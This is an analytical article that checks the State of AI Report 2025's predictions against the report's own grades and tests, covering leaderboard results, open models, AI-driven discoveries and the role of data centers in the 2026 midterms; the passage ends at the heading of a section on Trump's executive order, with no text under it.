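# The State of AI Report 2025's ten predictions for 2026 and how they turned out

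## The ten predictions and how they are graded

The State of AI Report is a free annual survey of artificial intelligence (AI) that covers research, industry, politics and safety. Nathan Benaich, a venture investor, has published it since 2018. Ian Hogarth was his co-author for the first five years, and since then Benaich has produced it with the team at Benaich's firm, Air Street Capital. In the *State of AI Report* reference page of July 2026, Benaich describes Air Street as investing between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in "AI-first" companies in the United States and Europe.

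Every edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) came out on 9 October 2025, and its predictions cover the twelve months after that date. The 2026 edition came out on 8 October 2026, the day Benaich announced it in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The grades therefore appeared a day before the forecast period ended and almost four weeks before the US elections that one of the predictions concerns.

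The table lists each prediction and its grade from the public scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. Phrases in quotation marks are from the original predictions. A hit came true, a partial was right about the direction but failed a stated condition, and a miss did not come true.

| Prediction, October 2025 | Grade, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A "major retailer reports >5% of online sales from agentic checkout", while spending on AI agent advertising reaches $5 billion. | Miss |
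| A major AI lab "leans back into open-sourcing frontier models" in order to gain the favour of the Trump administration. | Hit |
| Open-ended agents make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end", from the hypothesis through experiments and revisions to the paper. | Partial |
| A cyber attack driven by deepfakes or agents triggers the "first NATO/UN emergency debate on AI security". | Partial |
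| A "real-time generative video game" becomes the most-watched title of the year on Twitch. | Miss |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a doctrine of foreign policy, as "some nations cannot or fail to develop sovereign AI". | Miss |
| A film, short or long, made with "significant use of AI" both "wins major audience praise and sparks backlash". | Partial |
| A lab in China "overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. | Hit |
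| "Datacenter NIMBYism takes the US by storm" and "sways certain" elections in 2026, either midterms or races for governor. | Partial |
| Trump signs an executive order "to ban state AI legislation", and the order "is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS". | Partial |

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps. Agentic checkout is a purchase that an agent completes, not one that AI advice only influenced. Frontier models are the most capable of their time. LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes, while Artificial Analysis ranks them by a set of tests. Twitch is a live-streaming site where people watch others play games. Sovereign AI is a country's capacity to build or run AI without depending on foreign suppliers, and AI neutrality means that a country aligns its AI supply with neither the United States nor China. NIMBYism, from "not in my back yard", is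 local opposition to construction. SCOTUS is the US Supreme Court. Another version of the last prediction, which circulated in 2025, doesn't mention the Court.

### The grading rules

Benaich and his team grade their own predictions. Under the rules in *How Accurate Is the State of AI Report?*, each prediction should be checkable within about a year, and each grade comes with a one-line reason. A prediction can earn a partial grade if the event happened on a different scale, if somebody other than the named actor led the trend, or if the outcome fell just short of the threshold. The team concedes that grading takes judgment and advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

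The data center prediction, one of the 2025 partials, fits that definition poorly. Its condition about the November elections had not failed when the prediction was graded, because the results were not yet in.

The State of AI Report also promises never to edit a prediction's wording after publication and never to revise a verdict quietly. There is at least one exception to the first promise, which the report's scorecard discloses. It is a 2023 prediction about a large AI company and a maker of inference chips, which run trained models. According to a note beside the prediction, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". The scorecard counts the prediction as a hit, citing among its reasons that large cloud companies build their own chips.

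The second promise is harder to check. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the report's own grades for its 2024 predictions. He listed two as "No": that a foreign state's investment in a US lab would trigger a national security review, and that the European Union's AI Act would start more softly than expected. The scorecard now shows both as partials. Because his list is a summary, it does not prove that anyone changed a grade. Both versions have five full hits out of ten, but with half credit for partials, the 2024 predictions score 60% on the scorecard and 50% on his list.

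### Tests written before the grades

By July 2026 the report's website carried eight essays on the ten open predictions, describing what evidence would count as a hit. These tests are the best available check on the grades, because many of the predictions depend on loose words such as "major", "meaningful" and "sways". Anyone who defines such a word after seeing the result can pick the meaning that fits. The essays committed to a reading before all the results were known.

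Some of the tests in State of AI Report's articles are precise. For the retailer prediction, *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* requires a retailer to state the 5% figure publicly, for example in its earnings, and counts only purchases completed by an agent. For AI neutrality, *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* requires a government or bloc to formally adopt non-alignment in, for instance, computing procurement or technical standards. On Chinese models, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* states that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". Under *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, a clean hit on the executive-order prediction needs a Supreme Court ruling.

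The tests also have weaknesses. The same people wrote the predictions, the tests and the grades. They wrote the tests about nine months into the window, when some of the evidence was already available. For example, President Trump had signed his order on state AI laws in December 2025. A test can also be easier to pass than its prediction. Acceptable evidence for the data center prediction includes campaign ads and candidates' platforms, which can show that an issue mattered to a campaign but are weak evidence that it changed a result.

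A reader can check any of the grades by splitting the prediction into its conditions, looking for evidence on each condition from within the forecast window, applying the July test, and comparing the outcome with the published grade. The last step is to add what has happened since.

Splitting the predictions into parts comes first because seven of the ten join an event to something else. The retailer prediction needs two numbers, the film needs both praise and backlash, the data center movement has to spread and also sway elections, and the executive order needs a court ruling. In the other three, the link is a cause or a motive. An attack has to trigger the debate, countries have to turn neutral because they lack sovereign AI, and a lab has to release its models in order to please the administration. Benaich reasonably argues that keeping every part makes the scorecard test the actual claim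 and not "a looser thematic match". Some parts are missing from the short versions that Air Street Press (2025), the firm's newsletter, published when the report launched. "Trump bans state AI laws" omits the court ruling, and "Datacenter NIMBYism hits US elections" could come true even if the movement changed no election results.

Later events matter because a prediction can be early without being wrong. The State of AI Report says that its misses have had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded that a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The prediction still counts as a miss because it was for twelve months. The data center prediction is a special case because it names the 2026 elections,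 so the November results bear on whether it came true even though they fall outside the twelve months.

### The score and the record since 2018

The strict hit rate counts only full hits, which gives 2 out of 10, or 20%, for the 2025 predictions. The half-credit rate adds half a point for each of the five partial hits, which gives 4.5 out of 10, or 45%.

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48% (33/69), or 57% (39.5/69) if each partial counts as half a hit. Excluding the latest ten predictions, the 2018 to 2024 editions had 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses out of 59, for rates of 53% and 59%.

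On the strict measure, 2025 is easily the worst year. The previous low was 2018, with 3 hits out of 8, or 38%. On the half-credit measure, 2025 looks unremarkable, one percentage point above 2018's 44%, because 5 of its 10 predictions were graded partial. In earlier editions, 8 of 59 were, or about one in seven. Partials supplied 2.5 of the 4.5 points in 2025, compared with 4 of 35 in the earlier editions. If each prediction still had a one-in-seven chance of being graded partial, independently of the others, a batch of ten would have five or more partials less than 1% of the time.

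So something changed, either in the predictions or in the grading. The joined-up wording is a better explanation than a harder mix of subjects, since a prediction with two conditions can easily meet one and fail the other. Four of the five partials have that form, and the grade of the fifth, on scientific discovery, depends on how one reads "meaningful". The mix of subjects does not explain the change. If every 2025 prediction had done as well as earlier ones on its topic, the ten would have earned about 5.8 points, close to the old average, even though the scorecard labels three of them as geopolitics, where the earlier half-credit rate was only 38%. The 5.8 figure is rough because some topics had only three or four earlier predictions. The grading may also have become gentler, but checking that requires looking at the individual cases.

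### How likely the predictions were

A hit rate is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill unless one knows how likely the events were. One of the 2024 predictions, that challengers would make no meaningful dent in the market position of the chip company NVIDIA, was a hit, but Mowshowitz called it relatively easy. A new kind of video game topping Twitch within a year is much less likely, yet a miss on that prediction lowers the hit rate just as much. The State of AI Report makes a similar point in its own defence, arguing that most of its predictions concern unlikely events and so its record should not be compared with a coin flip. However, it does not attach probabilities to its predictions, so readers have to find the odds elsewhere.

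Mowshowitz collected probability estimates for the predictions soon after the 2025 edition appeared. He asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and added his own estimates. He then opened markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, and quoted early prices for five of the predictions.

| Prediction | GPT-5-Pro | Sonnet | Mowshowitz, before the market | Manifold, early price | Grade |
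|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic checkout | 18% | 8% | 25% | – | Miss |
| Open-sourcing by a major lab | 22% | 25% | 15% | – | Hit |
| Scientific discovery | 36% | 15% | 35% | 60% | Partial |
| NATO/UN emergency debate | 25% | 12% | 12% | – | Partial |
| Generative game on Twitch | 14% | 3% | 5% | – | Miss |
| AI neutrality | 25% | 20% | – | 29% | Miss |
| AI film | 68% | 55% | 80% | – | Partial |
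| Chinese lab on a leaderboard | 74% | 60% | 55% | 34% | Hit |
| Data centers and elections | 23% | 18% | 15% | 41% | Partial |
| Executive order (version without the Supreme Court) | 35% | 35% | 25% | 19% | Partial |

Adding up a column gives the number of hits that the forecaster expected. GPT-5-Pro's odds add up to 3.4 (Mowshowitz reports the model's own total as 3.1) and Sonnet's to 2.5. The actual number was 2. If the ten events were independent, the count would typically differ from GPT-5-Pro's total by about 1.4 through chance alone, so two hits is slightly low but ordinary. The 20% strict rate looks much less bad against these odds than against the 53% of earlier years. Both models rated the Chinese lab prediction, one of the two hits, more likely than not, but no forecaster put the other, the open-source prediction, above 25%.

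Mowshowitz called the ten predictions "aggressive", but *The Year AI Went Industrial*, published in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, said they "mostly seem like matters of course". It gave three examples: agents making more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, an AI-made film attracting a large audience, and opposition to data centers swaying state elections. The State of AI Report later graded the first a miss and the other two partials. The Batch's paraphrases left out the advertising figure and the backlash against the film, which made the predictions easier to meet and may explain part of the disagreement.

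The Manifold markets cannot serve as an independent check on the grades, because Mowshowitz said he would resolve them using the report's own assessment or, if none was published, by putting the exact wording to Anthropic's strongest model. He trusted the report's self-grading because it had been strict the year before. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom he quotes, thought the report could have claimed seven or eight out of ten for 2024 instead of five.

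That rule does not cover a partial grade. Manifold's *SOAI#10*, the market on the executive order, resolves to YES or NO according to the authors' grade. Its price was 19% soon after it opened and had reached 82% at some point after Trump signed the order in December 2025. One trader thought it very likely that the authors would count the prediction as fulfilled, but they graded it a partial, for which the market has no outcome. The fallback to an AI model does not apply either, because the authors did publish a grade. A market on any of the other four partials has the same problem. An earlier set, Manifold's *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025*, allowed "N/A" as well as YES and NO.

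### Air Street's investments

Benaich invests in the industry whose progress he grades. In April 2026 Air Street Press, in its *State of AI* newsletter, announced a new $232 million fund for AI-first companies in software, infrastructure, biotechnology and defence. Benaich says his survey is independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it, but a lack of sponsorship doesn't rule out a conflict from its publisher's investments. The Batch noted in 2025 that he acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them.

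In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) mentions his investments in Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey while discussing robotics and simulated worlds, and in Profluent while discussing protein design. The scorecard's reasons for the ten grades mention none of these five, but they do cite four other young companies: Poolside and Reflection for open models, Edison Scientific for scientific discovery, and Instinct for shopping agents. Benaich introduces most of his holdings with "companies like", so his list is incomplete, and readers can't tell from it whether Air Street has a stake in any of the four. The scorecard has no note on holdings beside the grades. Such a note would be most useful on the open-model prediction, because it is one of only two hits and the published reason for it begins with Poolside.

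## Predictions about Chinese models, open models and scientific discovery

The two predictions graded as hits, about a Chinese lab and about open models, look more like partial hits under the July 2026 tests. The prediction about scientific discovery did earn a partial, but the published reason omits the best candidate for such a discovery.

### A Chinese lab at the top of a leaderboard

The State of AI Report 2025 predicted that a lab in China would overtake the "US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard". It gave as examples LMArena and Artificial Analysis, which rank models very differently.

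On LMArena, since renamed Arena, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, which is about 53% for a lead of 20 points and 57% for a lead of 50.

Arena keeps separate boards for different kinds of work. The overall board covers requests of all kinds, while the WebDev board covers front-end development, or building the web pages that users see. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the boards by the Chinese technology site IT之家, cautions that votes reflect people's preferences and not absolute ability, that scores on different boards are not comparable, and that a gap within the margin of error counts as a tie.

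The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores each model from 0 to 100 by weighting and combining its benchmark results. According to the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weighting, and the index does not account for each benchmark's difficulty. The blogger therefore treats the index as a guide to everyday usefulness, not general ability.

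Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Within days it was first on the WebDev board. It was ninth on the overall board, with 1486 points against 1507 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so voters comparing the two would be expected to prefer Fable 5 about 53% of the time. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

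| Week in 2026 | First on WebDev | Kimi K3 on WebDev | First overall | Kimi K3 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–19 July | Kimi K3 | 1st | Claude Fable 5 | 9th |
| 17–23 August | Claude Opus 5 | 2nd | Claude Fable 5 | 10th |
| 24–30 August | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 3rd | Claude Fable 5 | 10th |
| 23–29 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 23rd | Gemini 4 Carbon | 22nd |

*Kimi K3登顶前端开发榜 AI大模型竞争转向场景落地* (2026), from the financial news site 中财网, reports that Kimi K3 still led WebDev by 48 points on 28 July. 网易's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a reprint of the same weekly summary, shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in first place for at least the second week running in the week of 17 to 23 August. Kimi K3's lead therefore lasted about a month at most.

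A second Chinese model then took first place on WebDev, a result the scorecard omits. At the end of August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-0902 had 1691 points and Claude Opus 5 had 1687. Alibaba's score had a 19-point margin of error, so this was a tie under the rule that IT之家 prints with every table. A week later the Alibaba model was fourth.

On the plain wording, the hit is fair. The prediction names Arena, WebDev is one of Arena's boards, and a Chinese model led it by a clear margin. The wording does not require first place overall or a lead of any particular length. The published reason describes the result as "a lead on one major task leaderboard, not overall or sustained model supremacy".

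For its stricter July test, the State of AI Report excluded narrow subtask wins and said that the result should cover broad capability, remain visible after routine updates and be strong enough to affect what practitioners think. Kimi K3 easily met the last condition. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* described dazzled developers and a jolt to Silicon Valley, at a time when US policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3's lead also outlasted the first weekly update, though not Anthropic's next major release. But the lead was in front-end development, which is only one kind of coding, so it does not show broad capability.

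Under that test, the prediction would have earned a partial grade. In his launch essay for the 2026 edition, Benaich says his team was right about "a Chinese lab topping a major task leaderboard". The original prediction was about overtaking the frontier and did not include the word "task".

Kimi K3 had not overtaken the frontier overall. scaling01 estimated that the best US models had matched its score 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's method fits one statistical model to many benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so a good score on an easy benchmark counts for less. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12.

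American labs again lead Arena's overall and WebDev rankings. In the last week of November, IT之家 reported that Google models held the top three places overall, with Gemini 4 Carbon first. Claude Fable 5.2 led WebDev, two points ahead of another Anthropic model. The highest-ranked Chinese models were Kimi K3, at 22nd overall, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, at ninth on WebDev. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index when the 2026 State of AI Report came out in October. scaling01's trend lines from July show Chinese models passing American ones on that index in late 2027, but not on Epoch's index.

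### A major lab returns to open models

The other hit is the prediction that a major lab "leans back into open-sourcing frontier models" to please the Trump administration. It has four conditions: the company must be a major lab, it must be returning to open-sourcing its models, the model must be at or near the frontier, and the motive must be political.

The State of AI Report bases the grade on three companies. Poolside, a start-up that makes coding models, released the weights of Laguna M.1 and Laguna S 2.1. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra. Reflection, another start-up, committed to open weights. The report also cites major labs' backing of advocacy for American open-weight models.

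OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, do not count towards this prediction, although they were the company's first with open weights since GPT-2. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, the essay with the July test for this prediction, excludes them because they came out before the prediction and were a tier below the frontier, with reasoning close to that of OpenAI's smaller o4-mini model.

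Of the three companies the scorecard cites, only NVIDIA is clearly major, though it is better known for its chips than its models. Reflection had raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation, but its first releases were still pending in July 2026, according to the State of AI Report.

The condition about returning to openness is harder to apply to NVIDIA and Reflection. A lab can only lean "back" into openness if it has left it, and NVIDIA had released open Nemotron models well before October 2025. Reflection was already calling itself America's open frontier lab when it raised its money, and the July essay lists that among the signs visible before the prediction came out. If gpt-oss is too early to count, Reflection's commitment is too. The wording fits OpenAI and Meta much better because both had released important models openly in the past.

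There is also little evidence that the American open models were near the frontier. In July 2026 the State of AI Report still described gpt-oss as the most capable open-weight release from a major US lab. Either Nemotron 3 Ultra came out later, or the report did not count it as a stronger model from a major lab. No model from NVIDIA, Poolside or Reflection was in Arena's overall top ten in any of the four weeks in the table above. Arena does not rank every model, so this is weak evidence, but Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised to release, was in the top ten in three of those weeks.

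The best evidence of a political motive is an industry letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft posted in August. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, NVIDIA, Poolside and Reflection, but Anthropic did not.

The letter presents open weights as a matter of national leadership. It argues that they widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from relying on a single supplier. It concedes that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, but argues that defenders against cyber attacks need models as capable as the attackers'. It asks policymakers to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also defends distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another.

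The letter's language is political, but it does not mention President Trump or his administration. It also announces no model and commits nobody to releasing one, so a company could sign it and keep its best models closed.

OpenAI and Meta seem to have kept their frontier models closed. If gpt-oss was still the best open release from a major US lab in July 2026, neither company had opened a better model by then. Meta's Muse Spark ranked seventh on Arena's overall board that month, so gpt-oss could have been the best open release only if Muse Spark's weights were closed. The scorecard, published in October, lists no open release from either company, and it surely would have included a frontier model if either had opened one during the year.

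NVIDIA is the best case for saying the prediction came true. It is a very large company, released a flagship model within the year, and signed a letter about American leadership. But it had been releasing open models all along, and it has a good commercial reason to do so, because it sells more chips when other people use open models.

No single company meets all four conditions. The trend towards political support for open models was real, and the State of AI Report's grading rules reserve the partial grade for cases such as "the right trend through the wrong actor". In his launch essay, Benaich counts the prediction as right because "AI labs" leaned back into open source, but this omits the prediction's words "major" and "frontier".

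### Agents make a scientific discovery

The third prediction was that open-ended agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end". State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* requires the AI system to drive the work from hypothesis through experiment and analysis to paper. People may set the broad domain and provide laboratory access, but they cannot "quietly supply the central idea". A claim is most convincing if other scientists reproduce the result, experts in the field confirm it, or a serious venue accepts the work knowing what the agent did.

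The essay gives AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, as an example that falls just short. The agent found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969. A computer can check the result, but people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the agent's attempts and decided that the answer mattered.

The State of AI Report graded the prediction a partial, saying that Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Gemini Co-Scientist had all reported discoveries, "but their significance was not broadly agreed".

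Edison Scientific grew out of the non-profit FutureHouse and runs a system called Kosmos. Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?* describes a typical run, in which Kosmos works for about 12 hours, reads some 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Independent reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked 850 of its claims and found that the evidence supported 79.4% of them. The figure was 85.5% for claims drawn from data but only about 60% for hypotheses that connected different fields, which are the most likely to be new. In one case, Kosmos proposed a mechanism linking the enzyme SOD2 to how tumours cope with oxidative stress. Reviewers accepted many of the steps but disagreed about whether the mechanism as a whole was new.

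Co-Scientist has firmer laboratory results. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates based on his expertise and reading, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. Co-Scientist picked the drugs that worked in these tests, but Peltz chose the disease and the approach, and the article does not credit Co-Scientist with running the tests or writing a paper.

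Google DeepMind's other example is less useful for this prediction. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London gave Co-Scientist a problem about how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Within two days, its top-ranked explanation matched one that his team had spent most of a decade working out and had not published. This was an impressive test of the system's reasoning, but it happened before the forecast window, and the team had already made the discovery.

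The scorecard names the Qiushi Engine but doesn't describe what it found, how the finding was validated or what people contributed, so the example adds little support for the grade.

The bigger problem with Kosmos and Co-Scientist is how much of the work people did. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that in the well-known successes, human researchers still specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success. It also reports that when 12 frontier models from four providers generated hypotheses in two natural sciences, their answers converged in meaning, which is a bad sign for agents that are supposed to supply an original central idea. The July essay itself classed Google's Co-Scientist as a helper in research that people lead.

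Bisht and colleagues make an exception for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within seconds, and do not dispute claims of autonomy there. The reason given in the scorecard does not mention mathematics, although Benaich's launch essay reports that nine problems from Epoch AI's collection of open problems have been solved, four of them by AI autonomously.

The most important omission is a result from May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The result is hard to call insignificant, but it doesn't clearly pass the July test, because Erdős had already posed the question and a specific conjecture is much narrower than a broad domain.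 AlphaEvolve fell short for much the same reason. A partial is therefore a sensible grade, but because a person chose the question, rather than because experts doubted that the answer mattered.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. If the agents picked it out by themselves, they came closer than OpenAI's model to choosing their own question. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like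 discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Anthropic had said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

The result of the July test depends on this dispute, because the test excludes any discovery whose central idea came from a person. When the forecast window closed, nobody knew what the enzyme system did, so the meaning of the finding was also unsettled.

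The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, came too late to affect the grade. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude did much of the work, but Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so the proof would not have fully met the prediction even if it had come earlier.

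## Predictions about elections, governments and security

The State of AI Report graded three of its four predictions about politics and security as partial and the fourth as a miss. Under its own July 2026 tests, the data center prediction would now be a hit, and the predictions about Trump's executive order and a NATO or UN emergency debate would be misses. The AI neutrality prediction is the only one whose grade matches its test.

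### Data centers and the 2026 elections

The first part of this prediction, that opposition to data centers would take the country "by storm", had come true by October. Gallup's March survey found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant, as Benaich notes in his launch essay. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose from 49% in the spring to 61% by August, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *What can history teach us about data center resistance?* Because pollsters ask different questions, the rise in Annenberg's polls is better evidence of a trend than a comparison with Gallup's. Charles Franklin, who conducts the Marquette Law School poll, told Pluribus News that the backlash was the fastest development in his 15 years of polling Wisconsin.

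Local opposition also blocked or delayed at least 45 data center projects worth nearly $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the consultancy 10a Labs. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that the tracker counted 20 projects worth $98 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The average value per project fell from $4.9 billion to about $1.5 billion, which suggests that opposition had spread from the largest projects to smaller ones.

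Electricity bills are the main grievance. PJM runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic, and its independent watchdog attributed $9.3 billion of one year's price increases to demand from data centers. Tran puts that at $300 to $400 per household, though some analysts partly blame PJM's forecasts and market rules. Residents also worry about water and farmland, and the issue has brought conservative ranchers together with environmental groups, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). Building trades unions support the projects because their members work on them.

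Politicians changed course quickly. New York became the first state to impose a one-year moratorium on large data centers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development", began pushing to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax breaks, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a Republican primary for the House after running ads that promised to stop data centers.

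#### The results of 3 November

On election day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on whether to limit development, mostly through bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Ballotpedia, an election reference site, counted 40 wins for restrictions. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, cites that figure, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts 39. One of the 41, in Kansas, concerned battery storage. The measures are strong evidence of local opposition, which supports the first part of the prediction. They do not support the second part, that opposition would sway midterm or gubernatorial elections, because voters were choosing policies rather than office-holders.

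Democrats won the candidate races by a wide margin. By 6 November they had 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. A win this broad makes it hard to isolate the effect of one issue. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory anyway, although few people predicted its scale.

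Data centers were a campaign issue. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). CBS News exit polls (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Yet in an October NBC News poll, only 3% named them as the country's most important issue.

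None of these figures shows how many votes changed. CBS News found that most opponents of a local data center voted for Democrats, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose one. In the Massachusetts researchers' August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans did. Most Republicans in the exit polls also opposed a local data center, but they still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that another exit poll, for the advocacy group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, though an advantage on an issue can help a party without changing who wins.

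Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that lawmakers with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day counted as "boosters". But the article doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, so the pattern could simply mean that most Republicans favour AI and many Republicans lost.

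However, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine *Reason* suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats could not distinguish themselves on the issue. Campaigns may also have used these ads in harder races, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of whether the ads worked.

#### Individual races

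The Ohio Senate race is the strongest evidence for the prediction. Data centers had barely registered with Ohio candidates a year earlier, according to *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (Gearino, 2026). By September, an enormous project on federal land in the southeast of the state dominated the contest, The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026) reports. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, spent millions on ads that called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Another ad named a data center in Wood County and accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies and billionaires. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee privately warned AI companies that a Husted defeat could weaken support for data centers nationwide.

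Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, attribute Brown's victory to a focus on affordability. Data centers were part of that issue, since voters blamed them for higher bills, but affordability also covers much else. Brown might have won even without the data center issue, because of a national swing that also won Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa.

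Georgia's race for governor is a weaker case. Candidates' links to data center projects came under scrutiny in the October debates (State of AI Report, *The Calls We Got Right*). Keisha Lance Bottoms then beat Rick Jackson, becoming the state's first elected Democratic governor in over two decades (Rocha, 2026, *Keisha Lance Bottoms will be Georgia’s next governor in historic win*). On election night she had 55% of the votes counted by then (Duckett, 2026, *Election Results*). If the final margin was similar, data centers decided the race only if they moved about one voter in 20 from Jackson to Bottoms, or had an equally large effect on turnout. *Keisha Lance Bottoms Beats Rick Jackson, Becomes First Black Woman Governor* (Rahman, 2026) instead emphasises Trump's falling approval ratings and voters' frustration about costs and the Iran war.

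Some claims about other races are stronger. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the post of Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that a pledge to fight data centers was critical to that victory and that ranchers everywhere were worried about their water. But Tucker's own explanation is not independent evidence, and Democrats won bigger races in Texas that night. Aronoff makes a similar argument about a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator with the help of ads about "Data Center Darline", but those ads also attacked the senator over living costs and loyalty to Trump.

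Wisconsin is a counterexample. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, ran ads against "data center David Crowley". Crowley, a Democrat, had opposed any moratorium on data centers, but he came out for one under this pressure and beat Tiffany.

The prediction is a hit under the July test, which requires only that an AI infrastructure project "materially shaped" one of the year's races, with campaign ads counting as evidence. In Ohio, particular projects featured in the ads and dominated the contest.

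If "sways" means that the issue changed who won, the evidence is still inconclusive. With hundreds of seats at stake, an issue this prominent probably changed the result of at least one close race, but nobody has convincingly identified one. Comparing swings near proposed data centers with swings in similar places elsewhere would provide much better evidence than exit polls. The prediction is still a partial in the scorecard, although State of AI Report lists it first among the predictions it got right.

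### Trump's order on state AI laws

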